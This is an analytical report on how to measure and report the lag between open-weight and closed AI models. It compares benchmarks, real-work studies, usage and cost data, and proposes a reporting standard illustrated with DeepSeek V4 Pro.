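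Willingness to pay measures usefulness in money, but customers also pay for reliability, support and a supplier their lawyers trust. Continued use may mean that a model is worth keeping, or only that nobody has got round to replacing it. According to Lambert, users often set up an open model that performs well enough and then never replace it.

Time saved gives some idea of how much a lag matters. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) cites an experiment by Merali on consulting, data analysis and management, in which each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. At that rate, a job that takes an hour with a frontier model would take about two and a half minutes longer with a model six months behind. This estimate assumes that the lagging model is as useful as the older frontier model whose test scores it matches.

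### How to check a benchmark against real work

Researchers would need an outcome that played no part in building the benchmark, such as the share of a model's work that clients accept. They would give several models comparable jobs and see whether the models with higher scores also did better with clients. A common summary is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated:

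ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If a benchmark swaps the top two of five models and ranks the rest correctly, the correlation is still 0.9. If those two are the best closed model and the best open one, the benchmark gets the most important comparison wrong despite the high correlation.

To be a good basis for a lag, a benchmark must also treat open and closed models alike. Researchers could check this by fitting:

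outcome = a + b × score + c × open

"Open" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one. If c is negative, open models are less useful than their scores suggest. For example, if c is −3 percentage points of accepted work and the frontier gains one point a month, open models are three months further behind in real work than on the benchmark.

Such a study is difficult because users choose which model gets which job. When Hua pooled code changes from many developers, those made with Claude Opus 4.8 were accepted 2.6 percentage points more often than those made with the higher-scoring Claude Fable 5. When Hua compared changes by the same developer on the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was not statistically significant.

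Setting the tasks in advance avoids this problem but is expensive. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) estimates that the questions for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, cost more than $500,000 to produce. Some researchers instead give an agent a long, messy project, such as running a small shop. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* notes that such trials have small samples and often require human intervention.

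### Tests that agree with other tests

Benchmark developers often check a new test against older ones. *TRUEBench* (2025), which tests models as productivity assistants, ranks them in nearly the same order as GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, with correlations above 0.9, compared with 0.74 for Arena's human votes. Its developers take these correlations as a sign of reliability, but the correlations could equally mean that the test mostly measures exam skills.

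*On the Measure of a Model* (2025), by contrast, finds that models that do better on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't necessarily do better on Arena, and concludes that intelligence tests are a poor guide to general competence. However, a disagreement between two tests doesn't show which of them, if either, predicts usefulness.

Wan and colleagues tried to match the American economy more closely. They searched 4.5 million real chatbot conversations for requests from particular kinds of work, then had a language model compare ten models' answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini. Three of the ten, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, were open-weight, but none was small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

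gpt-oss-120b had a statistically significant lead in 35 of the 37 kinds of work where any model had one. It did better than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although on the ECI it is roughly seven points below o3. Whether this open model lags o3 at all therefore depends on the measure. Neither measure includes workplace results that could settle the matter, and the language model that judged the answers may simply favour a certain style.

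The same researchers found that their tests predicted GDPval scores for particular occupations better than general benchmarks did. Using these tests could save evaluators a lot of money, but GDPval is itself a benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the tests predict usefulness in real work.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Hua came closest to testing benchmarks against real work. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US export-control directive cut off all access to it until 1 July. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores almost 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems. Because the government chose the dates, developers changed models for reasons unrelated to their work.

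Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged within seven days by only 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

Ordinary upgrades had no clear effect either, although the newer models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Over five upgrades from one Claude model to the next, the merge rate fell by 0.9 points. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the interval (−4.9% to +10.2%) includes zero.

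The merge rate had little room to rise, because it was already about 95% before the upgrades. In 95% of the merges in a sample that Hua examined, the developer who wrote the change also merged it, so a merge mostly means that a developer was content with their own work. The weekly count had more room to rise, and its interval allows a 10% increase in output, which many employers would pay for. Hua's results make a large effect on routine coding unlikely but leave a moderate one possible.

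The study also found that 82% of these developers' pull requests named Fable 5 while it was first available, but only 27% did in the two weeks after it returned. Curiosity about a new model probably explains some of the early use, but many developers seem to have found a lower-scoring model adequate.

All the models in the study were Claude models. An open model 11 points behind might do just as well on the same work, or it might have weaknesses that SWE-Bench Pro doesn't measure.

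### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without telling them which were which. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR rescaled the results to count a 68% approval rate as 100%. On that scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automated test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

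Because maintainers reject some code that passes the tests, test scores overstate how much finished work models produce, but this may not affect the lag. If maintainers reject half of every model's passing code, the score gap and the frontier's yearly progress both halve, so the lag stays the same. The lag changes only if maintainers reject a larger share of some models' passing code than of others'.

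METR found such differences between closed models. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4 passed the automated tests on 60 of 95 problems, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. All five models were closed, so the study provides no evidence on whether maintainers would reject more of the passing code from open models.

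### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance jobs, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. There are 240 jobs, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, or about 38, 20 and 15 projects. Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8, although the two were only a few points apart on the Artificial Analysis index. (Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.)

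The models did no worse on projects that had taken the professionals longer. Task length, the basis of METR's time horizons, therefore does not predict well which of these jobs a model can do. Time horizons might still rank the models correctly.

None of the eight systems in the published results is open-weight. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which could make it cheaper to add open-weight models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human evaluators, but its ranking of the models correlated with theirs at 0.90. The threshold-crossing method needs only the order of the models, so a judge that overstates success rates could still be useful for measuring a lag.

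*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models, including open ones, on duties that workers in 35 occupations most wanted to hand over to AI, such as checking facts against several sources. Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 45.9%, and the three open models scored between 8.7% and 18.5%. But Opus 4.7 ran in Claude Code, so a comparison within a single harness, OpenCode, is fairer.

| Model in OpenCode | Released | Open-weight | Score |
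|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | No | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | No | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | February 2026 | Yes | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | No | 16.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | February 2026 | Yes | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No | 11.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Yes | 8.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | 8.5% |

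Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted version of an open-weight model, has a lag of 4.6 months, counted from Sonnet 4.5. The lag would be almost nine months if Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, could also have beaten Qwen3.5-Plus in OpenCode. That seems unlikely, because Opus 4 scored 21.9% in Claude Code, and Sonnet 4.5 scored almost six points higher in Claude Code than in OpenCode.

Some newer benchmarks are so hard that they don't separate the models. On GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, the best overall score is 12%, and nearly every model scores zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. By comparison, GDPval gives a model most of what it needs. One of its tasks, described in Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, is to write a price quote from a client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. GDPx instead puts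 the model in a simulated workplace, where one task is to search about 2,000 files for the facts of a company takeover.

In the same month, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two closed models that lead the ECI. In October, Epoch AI's Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham had found frontier models reliable on well-defined tasks but not on more open-ended ones. These results show limits of AI at work, but the six-model test cannot provide an estimate of the lag because every model failed it.

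### Tokens and money

The choices of paying customers provide evidence on a much larger scale. MIT Sloan describes a study by Nagle and Yue of OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models accounted for nearly 80% of the tokens and nearly 96% of the revenue. The difference between the two shares comes from price:

(96 ÷ 80) ÷ (4 ÷ 20) = 6

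Customers paid six times as much per token for closed models. Nagle argues in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that the dominance of closed models is not necessarily due to better quality. Habit, brand loyalty and company rules about suppliers could also keep customers from switching. But this argument depends on measured performance being a fair guide to quality. If open models do worse in real work than on tests, some of those customers were paying for a real difference in quality.

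By June 2026, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens in Tunguz's comparison of open and closed models on OpenRouter. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, their 30.9% of tokens would bring in about 73% of the revenue. Advocates of open models and closed developers could therefore each correctly claim the larger share, depending on whether they counted tokens or revenue.

Neither share measures usefulness well. Tunguz notes that token use surges after a launch, as developers try out the new model. Some models use far more tokens than others for the same job. OpenRouter also handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, and attracts people who like to switch between them.

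Open models are also widely used elsewhere. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. That is strong evidence of demand, but the total doesn't show how much of the work was difficult, such as legal analysis, and how much was simple, such as sorting emails.

An employer could test whether staff choose a model for its quality, rather than its price or reputation, by offering them several models under false names and at no charge to their departments. All the models would have to run in the same harness and under the same security rules. If staff kept returning to the closed model, price and brand could not be the reason.

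### Are open models less useful than their scores suggest?

Lambert thinks benchmarks have become a weaker guide to real performance. The tasks developers care about change every 12 to 18 months, and the industry takes time to learn to measure the new ones. Lambert's example is Google's Gemini 3, which had excellent scores but was hardly used for agents. The JobBench results fit this example, since Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than two of the three open models.

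Lambert also expects open models to struggle as closed developers move into accounting, law and healthcare, where training data are harder to get than public code, but he admits that there is very little evidence yet. JobBench results weakly support this, since all three open models did better in computing and mathematics than in business and finance. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 22.8% in computing and mathematics and 15.1% in business and finance, while GPT-5.2 scored 25.7% and 34.7%. But Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, had the same pattern as the open models, and there were only 65 tasks across all occupations.

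In *How far behind are open models*, the WeirdML team suspects that the lag in real work is even longer than the eight to ten months it found on private tests. It argues that closed developers probably have more varied data and more business customers, who can tell them where their models fail, but it labels this as speculation. Kimi K3's lag of 1.2 months on AA-Briefcase and Qwen3.5-Plus' probable lag on JobBench are evidence against a longer lag. However, both tests use checklists, and the team thinks developers train on tasks that are easy to check, so these results may understate the lag in real work.

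Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis prefer Fable 5 to the open model K3 for daily work, even though K3 may score higher on their own combination of benchmarks. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's software and largely to the limits of benchmarks. They also found that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 but wasn't better to use. Both of those models are closed, so the problem isn't unique to open models.

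Some people treat the Artificial Analysis index as a good guide to everyday usefulness. That is plausible because the index gives a large weight to office work and agent tasks, but the weighting doesn't show that models with higher scores produce more work that people accept.

The Remote Labor Index could test several of these views if its evaluators added K3. When the index launched in late 2025, eight to nine months before K3, the best system completed six of its 240 projects (2.5%). If the WeirdML team is right, K3 should complete about six or fewer. K3's place on the Artificial Analysis index, between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, implies 20 to 38. Its ECI score, slightly below GPT-5.5's, implies a little under 15. A difference between six and 20 or more out of 240 is unlikely to be due to chance.

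### When is an older model good enough?

For some jobs, the lag may not matter. The writer Drew Breunig, quoted by Willison (2026), called Fable 5 incredible but very expensive, and found Opus, GPT-5.6, K3 and "even GLM" good enough for most of the code needed.

Hua similarly suggests that merge rates are flat because developers mostly give agents tasks that older models can already do. In a survey Hua cites, more than half of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work.

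Even frontier models are not good enough for harder work. Fable 5 failed 84% of the freelance projects. It met every requirement in only 3% of AA-Briefcase tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

The lag matters for jobs that a frontier model can do and a trailing model can't. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed 23 more projects than GPT-5.5. If Fable 5 also completed every project that GPT-5.5 did, the choice between them changed the outcome of fewer than one project in ten.

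The cost of checking the work also affects which model is the better buy. If a buyer checks every attempt and tries again after each failure, then on average:

cost per accepted job = (cost of running the model + cost of checking) ÷ acceptance rate

The Decoder reports that an AA-Briefcase task cost about $0.04 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash and more than $31 with Fable 5. Suppose, hypothetically, that the cheap model succeeded 30% of the time and the expensive one 60%. If checking each attempt cost $10, an accepted job would cost about $33 with the cheap model and $68 with the expensive one. If checking cost $60, an accepted job would cost about $200 with the cheap model and $152 with the expensive one. The costs per accepted job would be equal if each check cost about $31.

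Checking a stronger model's work may take more effort. Artificial Analysis found that weaker models make obvious mistakes, such as overlooking relevant files, while stronger ones miss details that a reviewer would notice only by piecing together several sources.

The "good enough" argument matters most for models that fit on a single graphics card, but none of the open models in these trials is that small. In a comment on *How far behind are open models*, the programmer who uses Qwen3.6 27B for boring work says they think a model becomes worth having when it reaches certain fixed levels of ability, however far ahead the frontier is. They suggest that an open model as good as Sonnet 4.5 would be viable for an experienced developer. Other users could check this on their own work with the method in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, which is to pick tasks that people do regularly,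 try them on current models and repeat the trial as models improve.

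## How should a lag estimate be reported?

Anyone who publishes a lag estimate should state the models compared, the test, the rule used to calculate the lag, and the date of the comparison. The test usually matters most, but the other choices can also add or remove months, and headlines rarely mention them.

### How much hardware does the model need?

In September 2026 Mozilla charted the best open models by the hardware they run on. As Tom's Hardware reports, the gap to the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis index depended heavily on the size of the machine:

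| Hardware for the open model | Gap in index points |
|---|---|
| No limit | 3 |
| One server | About 10 |
| One graphics card | About 23 |

The three-point gap belongs to Kimi K3, whose weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla lists 64 or more accelerator chips for running it.

Mozilla's chart doesn't convert these gaps to months, but a rough conversion is possible. According to yaroslavvb, the first closed model to reach 51 points was GPT-5.4, in March. The best one-server model has 52.6 points, so its lag on 1 September was at most 5.9 months. The best one-card model has 40, so its lag was at least 5.9 months. (This ignores a small correction to the index between the two sets of scores.)

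Mozilla's headline estimate of 4.4 months compares models through hosted services, so it sets no limit on the hardware they can use. A hospital that has to keep patient records on its own single server should not rely on it.

"One graphics card" is also too vague, and a memory limit in gigabytes would avoid confusion. The best gaming cards have about 30 gibibytes available, while Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes and still fits on one data-centre card. When Inkling-Small came out in July 2026, it trailed the frontier by about 9 months on the ECI. The best scored model that fits on a gaming card, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trailed by about 15 months on the same day, partly because Epoch AI had no score for any newer model of that size.

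### Can anyone download it yet?

In late October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, but its weights hadn't been released yet. The best downloadable model was 26 points behind.

Moonshot had given a date, but DeepSeek released its August update to V4 Pro as a paid service without an obvious announcement. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, could not at first confirm that the weights would follow. The updated model was closed until DeepSeek released them. The safest end date for an open model's lag is therefore the day its weights came out, with the announcement date alongside if the two differ.

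The update also shows why the exact version matters. The April version of V4 Pro has an ECI of 149.2 and trailed the frontier by 8.5 months at release, while the August version has an ECI of 155.2 and trailed by 6.2 months.

Some downloadable models come with legal limits on their use. Epoch AI classifies open-weight models as unrestricted, restricted-use or non-commercial. V4 Pro is unrestricted, but Cohere's Command A is non-commercial, so a company choosing a model for its business should leave Command A out of the comparison.

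### Which closed models count?

Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too short because leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models. Counting those unreleased models would clearly widen the score gap, but the effect on the lag is less obvious.

On the ECI, Kimi K3 lags the frontier by 4.4 months. The lag is counted from 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which passed K3's level. Including Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview doesn't change the lag, because that model, though stronger, dates from 7 April. The lag would be longer only if a closed developer had an unreleased model as good as K3 before 5 March.

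Closed developers probably had a finished but unreleased model when Moonshot announced K3, since developers test models before release. But Moonshot presumably also had K3 for a while before announcing it. If closed developers held finished models for two months and open developers for one, the lag between finished models would be only one month longer than the lag between releases.

An unreleased model changes a forward-looking lag immediately, because it becomes the new target. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. An agency preparing for open models with the same abilities should count Mythos Preview. CAISI's chart suits a buyer because it includes only publicly released models, and CAISI labels it that way.

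### How much reasoning, and at what price?

Users can choose how long a model reasons, and longer reasoning costs more. On the Artificial Analysis index, that choice alone can put Claude Opus 5.5 well below K3.1 Pro or well above it. The ECI can't show this effect. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5.5 the same score with no reasoning as at its highest setting, apparently because the ECI rates each model as a whole.

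More reasoning can also make up for a smaller model. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4 Flash, which has less than a fifth of V4 Pro's parameters, reaches similar results on reasoning tests when it gets a larger reasoning budget, but still trails on the hardest agentic tasks. V4 Flash wrote 240 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index, while V4 Pro wrote 190 million (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

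Comparing a model only with others that cost no more can remove the lag altogether. V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier, but when CAISI looked for American models that were about as good and cost no more per token, it found only GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model then about five weeks old. GPT-5.4 mini scores 749 on CAISI's ability scale and V4 Pro scores 800, with overlapping margins of error, so the two were roughly level.

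CAISI compared the full cost of tasks that both DeepSeek's V4 Pro and the OpenAI model solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than the OpenAI model's. Token prices alone would not have shown which model was cheaper, because DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for fresh input but about a quarter less for output.

Open models aren't always cheaper. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.21 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna, which scores four points higher on the ECI. Among the top models, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored two points higher than K3 and cost $1.04, and Claude Fable 5 scored one point higher than Sol and cost $2.75. A buyer would learn more from these prices than from K3's lag of 1.2 months behind Fable 5.

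### A reporting standard

| What to state | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact version, and the date its weights came out | V4 Pro's April and August versions had ECI lags of 8.5 and 6.2 months. |
| Memory needed | "One graphics card" could mean a lag of 9 months or 15. |
| Which closed models count | A price limit can remove an eight-month lag. |
| Reasoning effort and cost per task | A lower setting can put a leading closed model behind an open one. |
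| The test, its version and who ran it | Settings, tools and faulty hosting all affect scores. |
| Whether developers could see the questions | The WeirdML team found lags of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. |
| The calculation rule | Epoch AI gets four months or six from the same data, depending on near-ties. |
| Whether the lag looks back or ahead | A forecast can be twice as long as the lag already measured. |
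| An interval, or "at least" | A difference of less than a point can add months. |
| The date of the data | A new leader can change the gap overnight. |
| The range across kinds of test | An average depends on which tests people happen to publish. |

Some publishers already do much of this. Epoch AI gives the six-month result of its stricter rule next to its four-month headline. yaroslavvb states the formula, dates the data, publishes the code, and explains why one model, Solar Mini, is missing from the chart. (The index ranked it above open models that were clearly stronger at the time.)

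CAISI fixed its suite in advance and published its token budgets. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, it writes that the model "probably" had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model. "Probably" is a simple way to express uncertainty when an evaluator hasn't tested every rival.

DeepSeek openly says that V4 Pro lags the frontier by "3 to 6 months" but gives no rule for deriving that range. On reasoning, it places V4 Pro above GPT-5.2, which came out 4.4 months earlier, and just below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out 2.1 months earlier. The usual threshold-crossing rule would therefore give a shorter lag than DeepSeek claims.

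Forecasts need a date that readers can check, such as the one in the title of Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*.

### An interval in months

Evaluators usually publish margins of error in points, which readers can't easily turn into time. V4 Pro's margin on CAISI's scale is 28 points either way, and the frontier was gaining roughly 54 points a month (460 points in eight and a half months):

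28 points ÷ 54 points per month ≈ 0.5 months

The margin of error in V4 Pro's score changes the estimated lag by only about two weeks either way. It doesn't cover the choice of tests, which affects the estimate far more.

For the ECI, an analyst can apply the threshold-crossing rule to both ends of Epoch AI's interval. In the September data, V4 Pro's 90% interval runs from 147.5 to 151.2. The first closed model to match the lower end is o3-pro, which gives a lag of 10.4 months. The first to match the upper end is Gemini 3 Pro, which gives a lag of 5.2 months.

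The same method would have been misleading on Epoch AI's earlier data, which run through June 2026. V4 Pro's score was almost the same in those data, but its interval ran from 146.9 to 156.9, which converts to a lag of 1.6 to 12.3 months. GPT-5 had nearly the same interval, although its score serves as a fixed point on the scale and Epoch AI gave it no interval in September. Most of the uncertainty in the earlier data was therefore probably shared by both models and had little to do with which was better. The best interval comes from recalculating the lag in each random sample of the benchmark scores.

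When no older closed model has taken a test, it is more honest to report the lag as "at least" some number of months than as an interval. On DeepSeek's internal agentic tests, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4 Pro. The lag is at least five months, and could be longer if a model older than Opus 4.5 would also have beaten V4 Pro.

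### Why the date matters

Between GPT-4's release and June 2026, the median leader on the ECI stayed on top for about seven weeks, so a score gap in a quarterly report may be out of date by the time people read it. Mozilla warns in its own caption that "the gap resets every release cycle".

A model's ECI score can also change without any new test of that model, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together as new results arrive. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a gap of about seven ECI points as similar to the difference between o3 and GPT-5. In its September 2026 data, the two models are just under three points apart.

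Early estimates may also leave out the newest models. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks to calculate an ECI, and V4 Pro still didn't have one a month after its release. This didn't affect Epoch AI's May estimate of the open-weight lag, because Kimi K2.6 was stronger, but omitting a better model could easily have changed it.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, filled in

The table covers the April version at its release on 24 April 2026. All the lags are backward-looking and compare V4 Pro, at maximum reasoning effort, with publicly released closed models. The weights came out the same day with no restrictions on use, and the model needs data-centre hardware.

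| Test | Who ran it | Questions | Closed model at that level | Lag in months | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen list | DeepSeek | Mostly public | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 | Not stated |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | Artificial Analysis (lag from yaroslavvb) | Mixed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek's agentic tests | DeepSeek | Private | Claude Opus 4.5 or older | At least 5 | Lower bound |
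| CAISI's suite | CAISI | Mixed | GPT-5 | About 8 | About half a month, from V4 Pro's score alone |
| ECI, September 2026 data | Epoch AI, partly from others' scores | Mixed | GPT-5 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 10.4 |

If near-ties count as catching up, as they do in Epoch AI's headline estimate, the ECI lag falls from 8.5 months to about five.

A short news story doesn't need the whole table. It could say: "DeepSeek V4 Pro, a free model that needs data-centre hardware, came out in April 2026 about two to eight months behind the best closed models, depending on the test." The full details can go in a note.

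None of these figures measures the lag of open models as a group. Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, has an ECI of 151.0, so the best open-weight model was only 5.2 months behind the frontier on the day V4 Pro came out. Artificial Analysis's index also had K2.6 two points ahead of V4 Pro in April, but version 4.1 of that index had V4 Pro ahead.

An average of the results would depend on which evaluators happened to test the model. The four results that aren't lower bounds average about five months, but another result like Epoch AI's would raise that to almost six without any change in the model.

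One odd test can widen a range, so evaluators should leave out saturated tests and name the tests that set each end. Readers can then judge how much weight those tests deserve.

### When is one number enough?

Most people will remember only one number, and a single series is the easiest way to see whether open models are catching up. Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models is a good compromise, giving an average lag of seven months with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. That range covers changes over time on one index, so it doesn't replace a range across kinds of test.

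Lag estimates in a series are comparable over time only if the test and the rule stay the same. Index owners have good reasons to replace tests, and Artificial Analysis publishes what it adds and removes. When the tests change, an evaluator should score the same models on the old and new versions for a while, so that readers don't mistake the effect of the revision for a change in the lag.

A lag estimate should also be expressed in time. Mozilla announced in July 2026 that the performance gap had narrowed to "just 3%", but readers can't convert that figure into months without knowing how fast the frontier was moving on the same measure.

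One number is enough if the reader would make the same decision at either end of the range. A lawmaker who wants to know whether the largest open models are several years behind would reach the same conclusion from a lag of two months or eight. GLM-5.2's lags on the main indices run from 3.4 to 6.9 months, so "about five months" is a fair summary for most purposes. For V4 Pro, a single number would hide too much of the range. A company deciding whether to wait for an open model should use the lag on the test closest to its own work, and a security agency should plan for the short end of the range.

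The agency also needs to know what open models can already do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Firefox users were at risk regardless of how many months GLM-5.3 lagged the frontier.
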